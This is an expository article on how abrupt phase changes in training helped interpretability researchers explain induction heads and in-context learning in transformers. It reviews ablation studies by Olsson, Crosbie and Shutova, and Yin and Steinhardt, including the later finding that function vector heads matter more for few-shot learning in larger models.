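# How sudden changes in training led to mechanistic explanations of neural networks

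## What is a phase change in training, and what would count as explaining it?

A phase change in neural network training is a change in a network's behaviour or internals that is brief compared with the periods of training before and after it. Most measures of a network drift slowly, but occasionally one hardly moves for a long time, shifts a great deal within a small part of the run, and then settles. Phase changes matter to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights and internal signals what computation it carries out. Two of the best-known results in that field concern networks that went through a phase change. One is the account of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue text which has occurred before. The other is the account of the Fourier circuit, which small networks use to do addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock.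 Whether the abrupt change helped researchers find these accounts is a separate question from whether the accounts are right.

### Training and how researchers measure it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps. At each step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted them, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the rule for updating the weights, but not the procedure that the weights end up implementing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to find out what that procedure is.

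A language model's only task during its main training is to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its loss at that position, measured in nats, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats when *p* is one half and 4.6 nats when *p* is one in a hundred. Loss curves plot the average over many positions, so a fall of 0.4 nats means that the model now gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability as before, as a geometric average (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

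During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the network's weights at particular points. Each checkpoint is a complete working network, so researchers can later run tests on it that nobody had thought of during training. They cannot recover what happened between two checkpoints, however, and a gradual change can look sudden if the checkpoints are far apart.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so low loss on them does not show that it has learned to handle others. Researchers therefore keep some examples back as a test set and measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on both sets. Test accuracy shows how well the network generalises beyond the examples it was trained on. Training and test accuracy can differ for a long time, as in grokking, where test accuracy climbs only long after training accuracy has reached its ceiling.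 Accuracy is also less sensitive than loss, because it counts only whether the top-ranked answer is right. The probability of the right answer can rise from 1% to 30% without changing accuracy if another answer still ranks higher. Accuracy rises only once the right answer ranks first.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers), its embedding. From there on each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the network reads that vector and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, as Barez and colleagues do, one layer works like this:

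$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is what its multilayer perceptron adds after reading $h'_\ell$, the stream with the attention output included. The final vector is the embedding plus the sum of what each component added across all layers. This is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of research, since researchers can examine what a single component added and remove it, though doing so also changes the outputs of later components that read it.

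Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at each position $t'$ up to and including $t$, and turns the results into weights:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

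The softmax function makes the weights positive numbers that sum to one. $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values determine what information it takes.

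A head might, for instance, put nearly all its weight on the previous position, and so write a record of the preceding token into each position. Other heads can then use this record. An attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a head can therefore choose where to attend based on what came before a token only if a head in an earlier layer has already written that information into the token's position.

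The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a larger size, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and maps the result back to the original size. Some of the networks researchers study have no MLPs. The way these networks use context is close to a sum of contributions from individual heads, which makes them much easier to analyse. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A component makes a token more likely by adding a vector that raises that token's logit relative to the others.

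### Three things that go by the name of phase change

People use "phase change" for events in quite different measurements. Sometimes they mean a bump in the loss curve. Loss typically falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, and a bump is an interval in which the fall steepens again (the loss need not rise). Olsson and colleagues found one early in the training of language models with more than one layer. The loss is averaged over so many tokens that, as they note, the emergence of arithmetic would hardly affect it, so a visible bump points to a change in a large number of predictions. But Barez and colleagues warn that most transitions are too small to show in the total loss, so a smooth curve is not evidence that nothing abrupt happened.

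People also use "phase change" to mean a jump in one measured ability. For example, the network's score on addition or a grammar test rises from near chance to near perfect over a few checkpoints, while the overall loss keeps falling as before. How sharp the jump looks depends partly on the choice of score, for the reason already given about accuracy.

The term can also refer to a rapid reorganization inside the network that is visible only through a quantity computed from the weights or internal signals. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracks one such quantity, "induction strength", which is the attention a head places on the correct label in the prompt minus the attention it places on the incorrect one. In that small network, induction strength rose at the same time as the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99%.

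A network's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time. In grokking, the circuit that generalises grows gradually while test accuracy stays low. The internals can also change while the behaviour does not, as in work cited by Barez and colleagues where different components take over an algorithm but the algorithm persists. Saying that a network went through a phase change is therefore not very informative unless one also names the quantity that changed.

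The term is an analogy borrowed from physics. Olsson and colleagues tentatively compare the change to melting ice. At a given pressure, ice melts at a definite temperature, and physicists have a theory of why a very large collection of molecules behaves so differently above and below it. In a training run, the change happens as the amount of training increases, rather than the temperature. It takes some number of steps, and may well look continuous if the checkpoints are close enough together. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" broadly for qualitative shifts, without assuming that they are discontinuous. Research would have to establish whether any of the physicists' mathematics applies to training.

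### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is an improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) describe it in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* as acquiring and applying new associations from the input alone. Researchers have measured two different things that fit this broad description.

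Brown and colleagues, who drew wide attention to in-context learning with the language model GPT-3 in 2020, were interested in solving a task from a few examples. A prompt might list three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and the model is scored on how often it supplies the translation. Kaplan and colleagues looked instead at how loss depends on a token's position in the text. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its start, and in-context learning in their sense is the amount by which loss falls as the context grows. This definition doesn't require a task or worked examples. A model that predicts an unusual surname better on its second appearance is learning in context by this standard.

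Olsson and colleagues adopted Kaplan's sense and reduced it to a single score, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative when context helps. Elsewhere they subtract in the opposite order, so the size of the gap is what matters. They call the two positions somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

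The two measures agree on average, but a result about one may not hold for the other. Few-shot accuracy depends on which tasks the experimenter picks, and a high score doesn't show whether the examples taught the model something or only indicated which of its existing skills to use. The position-based score doesn't require choosing tasks, but it lumps every use of context together. It is also a difference between two terms, so it can change when either term does. For example, when Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models, removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to *increase* in-context learning. Their explanation is that some tokens are predictable both with and without the earlier text, so damaging ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to supply.

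### What a mechanistic explanation must supply

Philosophers of biology have a detailed account of what separates an explanation from a description, and it fits neural networks fairly well. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organization. In the heart, the parts include four chambers and four valves. The chambers contract and relax, the valves block backflow, and blood moves round the body only because these parts are in the right places and act in the right order. In a transformer, the parts may be heads, MLPs or particular directions in the residual stream. The operations are things like copying a token's identity or comparing two positions, and the organization is which parts feed their output into which others. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out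 an identifiable computation.

Even an accurate description of behaviour supplies none of this. Saying that a powder has a hallucinogenic virtue, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), only repeats that it causes hallucinations. "The model acquired in-context learning early in training" has the same defect when offered as the reason the model now predicts repeated names. Prediction is also not enough, since a barometer reading can predict a storm without explaining it. Total detail does not help either. Millière and Buckner observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024) that one could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous composite function and still have no explanation of what it does in a particular context.

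An explanation also has to identify the mechanism the network actually uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts of how a system could produce a phenomenon from accounts of how it does so, or does so closely enough for the purpose at hand. Finding relevant information inside a network does not show that a proposed mechanism is the actual one. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one might read the word they spell from the ripples, but it would not follow that the pond represents the word. Better evidence comes from intervention, which means changing a part of the network and checking whether the network's behaviour changes.

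The most important intervention here is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reports that cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output of a trained network reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so those heads were not producing the answers directly. The second layer could still have needed information from them, because the cut left that route open. At earlier checkpoints, the first-layer heads did directly help lower the loss. An ablation result therefore applies only to the pathway and checkpoint tested.

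Removing a head can also make it seem more or less important than it is, as Olsson and colleagues explain for networks with MLPs. Removing a head with no meaningful role may change an MLP's inputs enough to disrupt the MLP, so the head looks important. Or an MLP mechanism may use two heads but work reasonably well with one, so removing either one looks harmless.

The philosophers also distinguish between explaining how a system does something (a constitutive explanation) and explaining how it came to do it (an etiological one). A circuit diagram of the finished network may be correct and complete without explaining why the circuit formed when it did, or why it formed so fast.

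### What a phase change can contribute to research

Bechtel and Abrahamsen remark that in biology, identifying a phenomenon comes before explaining it and prompts the search for an explanation. An abrupt change in training can help researchers identify a phenomenon, because a kink in an otherwise smooth curve is hard to ignore. The kink also suggests that something fairly self-contained may have formed in the network, but it doesn't show what formed, and researchers might have noticed the ability without it.

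A phase change can also narrow down when and where to look for a mechanism. Researchers compare checkpoints from before and after the change, see which predictions improved and which components changed, and treat those components as candidates. This narrows the search less when the checkpoints are far apart. Olsson and colleagues had as few as 15 checkpoints for their large models, and a good deal can change between two of those. Even with closely spaced checkpoints, many components may change in the same window, and researchers need to intervene on them to show which ones matter.

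Finally, a phase change can test an existing explanation. If a circuit is the main source of an ability, the ability should not become strong before the circuit forms, and anything that delays or speeds up the circuit should do the same to the ability. Agreement in timing alone is weak evidence, because a common cause could produce it. Olsson and colleagues raise this objection to their own hypothesis, suggesting that the network may at that moment learn to chain its layers together in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. A stronger test is to change the architecture so that the circuit can form earlier, then check whether the ability also appears earlier. This addresses whether the circuit's formation brought about the ability. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing a head from the finished model leaves that question open, because it shows only that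 the model needs the head at that checkpoint. When researchers had already worked out a circuit from the weights and only later found that it formed at a jump in the curve, the jump supported their explanation but did not lead them to it.

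## How were induction heads found, and what did the loss bump add?

A team at Anthropic published the induction head circuit before it published the phase change. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named the heads and worked out how they operate from the weights of small trained models, without looking at how those models had changed during training. Eleven weeks later, in March 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form during a bump in the loss curve, and that in-context learning improves sharply at the same time.

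Both papers credit Chris Olah, who led the first project. One credits him with discovering induction heads, and the other with first noticing the "induction bump", in a two-layer model. He also had the idea of checking which tokens' losses changed most over the bump, and he made the connection to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then carried out most of the experiments. These credits don't support the conclusion that a puzzling drop in the loss led researchers to the heads. A reader might draw that conclusion from the short history of interpretability in Barez and colleagues, which cites only the 2022 paper for induction heads.

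Neither statement includes dates. Olah may have noticed the bump before the first paper appeared, since Elhage and colleagues already announce a follow-up on induction heads in large models. They also don't say how he first found the heads, so they may not present the evidence in the order he found it. But their case for the circuit doesn't depend on any loss curve. The bump supported a much larger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, even in models whose weights nobody could yet read in this way.

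### Reading the weights of a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest transformers that might be informative, with at most two layers and no MLPs. They combined each head's query and key matrices into $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where the head attends, and its output and value matrices into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what it writes once it attends somewhere. In a one-layer model, multiplying each of these by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits gives two tables. The first lists how strongly each token attends to each possible earlier token, and the second lists how attending to a given token changes the logit of every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

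Large entries in these tables correspond to simple rules. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the logit of "mind". The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because one table determines where the head attends and a separate one determines what it writes. Most heads mainly copied. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model raised the probability of whatever token they attended to, in places where that token was already plausible. This copying is already a crude kind of in-context learning.

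A second layer allows heads to build on one another, because a second-layer head can compute its queries, keys or values from what a first-layer head wrote. To find out which heads did this, Elhage and colleagues compared the weights of every pair. For keys, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is large when the second head computes its keys from the directions in the residual stream that the first head writes to. They subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. In the model they analysed, one kind of connection stood out. Several second-layer heads computed their keys from the output of a single first-layer head, and that head attended mainly to the previous token.

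They then looked at what the second-layer heads attended to in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. It was often an earlier copy of the token that came next. One paragraph is weak evidence, so they also gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where nothing it had learned about English could help. In the repeats, the heads still attended to earlier copies of the next token.

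Olah later reported a bug in the team's software that had made this picture a little too simple. The software had computed a different quantity from the one in the formula, and that quantity happened to respond strongly to the kind of connection an induction head needs and filter out others. In the corrected plot, the link to the previous-token head is as strong as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

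### The circuit at work on a repeated name

In the Harry Potter passage, "The Dursleys" consists of four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When the phrase has occurred once and the text reaches "The Durs" again, the circuit produces "leys" in three steps.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. It writes this record in directions of the residual stream that are separate from those of the token's own embedding. The position of the first "leys" now carries both the information that its token is "leys" and the information that the token before it was "urs".
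2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "urs" from the current token, and its keys from the records of preceding tokens. The query matches the key at the first "leys", because "urs" came before it. Most of the head's attention therefore goes there.
3. The head takes the identity of the token at that position, "leys", and adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "leys".

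The token an induction head attends to affects only what the head copies, not where it attends. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

The matching step can be written as a formula. Leaving out scaling and other contributions to the score, the induction head's attention score from the current position $t$ to an earlier position $t'$ is

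$$s(t,t') \approx e_t^\top\, W\, e_{t'-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

Here $e_t$ is a list with a one in the entry for the token at position $t$ and zeros elsewhere, and $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. The superscripts mark the induction head and the previous-token head. The matrix $W$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If its large positive entries lie on the diagonal, the score is high when the token at $t'-1$ matches the token at $t$, as the circuit requires.

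Elhage and colleagues couldn't inspect the billions of entries in $W$, so they summarized it by its eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues roughly mean that tokens, or groups of similar tokens, match themselves. They did the same for the table that describes what each head writes, where positive eigenvalues indicate copying. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The researchers considered whether this was circular, since they had chosen these heads for the strength of the same connection they were now examining. But a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues, and its strength didn't imply copying.

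Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a different test of the account in a comment that Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper. His team found the same pair of heads in its own two-layer models. It replaced each head's attention with the idealised pattern from the theory and measured how much this reduced the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches of the current token, or to the first token if there was no match, recovered about 65%. Allowing the head to also match the last two tokens recovered another 10%. So the circuit seems right in outline, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution comes from something other than exact matching on one or two tokens.

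### Why one layer is not enough

An attention score depends only on the two positions being compared, so in a one-layer model a head's attention to "leys" cannot depend on what came before it. The head could learn to attend from "urs" to "leys" if the pair was common enough in the training data. But it would attend just as strongly to a "leys" that followed some other token, and it couldn't learn this for tokens that never appeared together in training. Adding a previous-token head to the same layer wouldn't help, because all heads in a layer compute their keys before any of them writes its output.

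Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that come close to induction. Their tokenizer treats "Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, for instance after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". These heads rely on table entries for that particular name, whereas an induction head applies one rule to any pair of tokens.

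Olsson and colleagues also report evidence that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, implements the rule differently from the two-layer circuit above. The earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and retrieves that copy's position in the text. The later head shifts the position forward by one and attends there. This works only in models that store positions in the residual stream, which Anthropic's models did not.

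### What changed during the bump

Reading weights this way becomes much harder once a model has MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues instead defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. A head counted if it attended to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raised the logit of the token it attended to (copying). To score prefix matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the share of attention that the head put on the right positions. In small models without MLPs, the scores correlated well with the measures based on weights.

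The new definition applies to any transformer, at any checkpoint. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used it on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families, and found likely induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers onward. In a second printed comment, he reports that when he repeated the Harry Potter paragraph, virtually every token of the repetition attended, in some heads, to the token that had followed it the first time. The heads are therefore not unique to Anthropic's models. Neither his comment nor Scherlis's reports a test of the phase change.

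Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, one run each. Most were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, which they trained on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 times. Six were larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, that Anthropic used for several projects. They measured in-context learning as the gap between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th. This gap was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window. The exceptions were the one-layer models, which formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning at any point.

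The bump in the loss curve also falls in this window. It is the only bump in the run, and for small models it is where the curve first separates from that of a one-layer model. Before the change, additional context largely stopped reducing loss after about the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept reducing loss well beyond that point.

Following Olah's idea, they broke the loss down by token. In the Harry Potter passage, most of the changes over the bump involved repeated text. The model became much better at predicting "leys" in a later occurrence of "The Dursleys", but worse at some other tokens. "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and after the bump the model gave "Potter" a lower probability there because it now predicted "D". This error points to copying, since a general improvement in prediction would not make the model worse at this token.

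One passage is only an illustration, and the agreement in timing also has weaknesses as evidence. All models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so they are not fully independent cases, although a second set of small models trained only on books changed in the same way. The training schedule could also have caused the change. Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, which is too late to explain it. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. That overlaps slightly with the phase change, which they place at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models. The rising learning rate can hardly be the whole cause, since the small one-layer models had the same schedule and show no bump.

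The flat line after the change is also hard to interpret. The gap is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, and the loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training. Reducing the loss by another 0.4 nats from a lower starting point is probably harder and may require mechanisms that form later. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the bump than at the end of training.

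### Moving the change by altering the architecture

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, with a small modification that they call "smeared keys". For each head $h$ they added one trainable number, $\alpha^h$, and replaced the key at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

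The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is near 0, the key at "leys" comes almost entirely from "urs", so the head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

If induction heads are the main mechanism, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models with smeared keys might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with and without smeared keys. The one-layer model went through the phase change only with smeared keys, and the two-layer model went through it earlier with them than without.

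A one-layer model has no layers to chain together, yet it improved too, which is some evidence against the worry that the common cause is the network learning to chain its layers. But smeared keys give a head information about the preceding token, which it could use for things other than induction. The experiment also didn't include models with more than two layers. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and they leave open whether larger models rely on more than that.

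### Removing heads one at a time

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations that Olsson and colleagues ran on the small models, removing one head at a time at many checkpoints. They ran the model once and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all heads to attend where they had before. In a model without MLPs, this subtracts exactly what the head contributes to the logits, apart from a rescaling step. Because the induction head's attention stays fixed, the method doesn't count a previous-token head's role in guiding it.

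In the small models without MLPs, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The only other possible source in a two-layer model of this kind is simple copying heads, which one-layer models also have.

The ablations connect the heads to the loss bump as well as to the score. For each small model, Olsson and colleagues recorded how the loss on 10,000 separate tokens changed between the start and end of the phase change, then compared those changes with the ones caused by removing a head. Removing an induction head shifted the losses in the opposite direction, much as if it had undone part of the phase change. This comparison covers far more text than the Harry Potter passage, and its result is hard to explain if the heads merely happened to form at the same time as the bump.

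Olsson and colleagues list the effects of removing two heads as unexplained. In the six-layer model without MLPs, removing a head that formed late in training had an effect similar to removing an induction head, although it was not one. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from the one expected. For models with MLPs, they regard the ablations as only suggestive evidence about whether induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning.

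### How far the evidence reaches in large models

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the larger models. A complete set requires removing every head in turn, and bigger models have more heads and take more compute to run each time. The larger models also had few checkpoints, each at twice as many training steps as the one before. One falls at about 2.15 billion tokens and the next, for most of these models, at about 4.3 billion, so only one lies within the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. Induction heads and in-context learning could therefore have developed at noticeably different times and still appear to coincide.

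"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes three individual heads in a 13-billion-parameter model, two of which go beyond literal copying. The first repeats text word for word. The second attends to words in the English and French versions of a sentence that correspond to what comes next in the German version the model is producing. The third handles a made-up classification task, in which each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for the type of pair. On problems like this, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, often skipping lines that shared a word but had a different type.

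All three heads count as induction heads by the test on random tokens, with prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94, though the translation head is a weak example because its copying score is only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. These examples make it plausible that the same circuit can match and copy meanings as well as exact tokens when earlier layers supply the right information. But three chosen examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way, and Olsson and colleagues could not trace the circuits behind these heads.

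They graded their own evidence accordingly. The table gives the strongest grade that they assigned to each claim.

| Claim | Small, without MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

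The argument for extending the findings from small models to large ones is mainly that the two behave similarly. Models of every size with more than one layer went through the change, gained about the same amount of in-context learning and formed induction heads. If large models used a different mechanism, one might expect these measurements to show some sign of it. The alternative that Olsson and colleagues take most seriously is that large models, which have many more heads, also form other kinds of multi-layer circuits during the same period of training. Above some size, those circuits could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, and the loss curve would look the same either way.

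## Do induction heads explain in-context learning in language models?

Induction heads account for much of what language models gain from repeated text, but in models with more than about a billion parameters, other heads seem to matter more for learning a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues had hypothesized more broadly that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in large models by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones.

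Whether induction heads explain in-context learning depends on which kind of in-context learning one measures. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recommend calling the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens the "token-loss difference", to distinguish it from accuracy on tasks shown by example. The two measures can give different results because many tasks have answers that appear nowhere in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" the model should produce "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, call such tasks abstractive and call tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive.

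### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the kind of ablations that Olsson and colleagues lacked for large models. They used two openly available models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B (about 8 and 20 billion parameters), and measured task accuracy instead of loss. They scored every head for prefix matching on repeated random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3%, roughly 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama, by replacing each head's output with its average output on ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

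They made up some of the tasks so that the models would have to rely on the prompt. In one, the label is "Foo" if a sequence of four letters repeats a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". To keep a shared word from revealing the answer, they excluded examples like "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark". The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ten examples. Guessing would give about 50%.

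| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on standard language tasks. In Llama, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task that involved telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads eliminated the benefit. The exception was a hate speech dataset, where the induction heads were not clearly more important than random ones.

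These results show that a few heads with high prefix-matching scores matter a great deal, but possibly for some reason other than induction. To check this, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. On the repeated letters, blocking 1% of the heads reduced Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as when they were removed. In InternLM, blocking 3% reduced accuracy to 61.2%, lower than when they were removed.

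This is good evidence that the heads depend on that attention pattern, but weaker evidence that they then copy the tokens they attend to. At the colon before the answer, the blocked tokens are the labels of the earlier examples, so a head that used those labels to identify the task would also fail. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that removing one set of heads can't show that no other mechanism contributes.

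### Function vector heads

By then, function vector heads were another candidate. Groups led by Eric Todd and by Roee Hendel had found that they could extract a compact representation of a task, called a function vector, from inside a model. Adding this vector to the model's internal signals can make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital, even when the prompt contains no useful examples. Function vector heads are the attention heads whose outputs supply the vector.

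Yin and Steinhardt identified them with a method from Todd's group:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for a task $t$ and averaged the output of head $a$. The result, $\bar{a}^t$, keeps what the prompts have in common, which is mainly the task.
2. They shuffled the answers in each prompt's examples, so that "Greece" might now go with "Beijing" and the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
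3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced the head's output with $\bar{a}^t$, and measured how much this helped the model predict the correct answer $y$.

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. A high average score across tasks means the head's output restores task information that the shuffled examples no longer supply. An induction head raises the probability of a particular token from the prompt, whereas a function vector head affects how later layers process the query.

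Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest they overlapped by 5 to 15%. The scores were still related. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores is therefore likely to remove some function vector heads too.

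When Yin and Steinhardt ignored this overlap, their results were in line with Crosbie and Shutova's. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, though removing function vector heads reduced it further. They then repeated the test, sparing any induction head in the top 2% for function vectors and any function vector head in the top 2% for induction. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing the remaining function vector heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

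The two kinds of heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, but the difference in their effects grew with model size. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. In models above 345 million, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function vector heads did, but this gap shrank as the models got larger.

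The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. They reduced this bias by choosing the function vector heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others. The exclusion rule also leaves heads that score high on both measures intact in both conditions, so the comparison can't show which of those heads' functions matters.

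Both sets of results can therefore be right. Crosbie and Shutova's most important heads may have both functions. Their made-up tasks also put the correct label in the prompt, where an induction head could copy it, while Yin and Steinhardt averaged over a mixture that included many abstractive tasks. The later results rule out, at least for these models, the idea that heads specialised for induction account for most few-shot learning.

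### Heads that change role during training

The developers of the Pythia models released checkpoints from throughout training, and Yin and Steinhardt examined eight from each of the seven models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose steeply, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until training ended.

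Many heads that became function vector heads started out with high induction scores, comparable to those of specialised induction heads. As training went on, their induction scores fell and their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the other direction, as the heads that ended up as induction heads had low function vector scores throughout.

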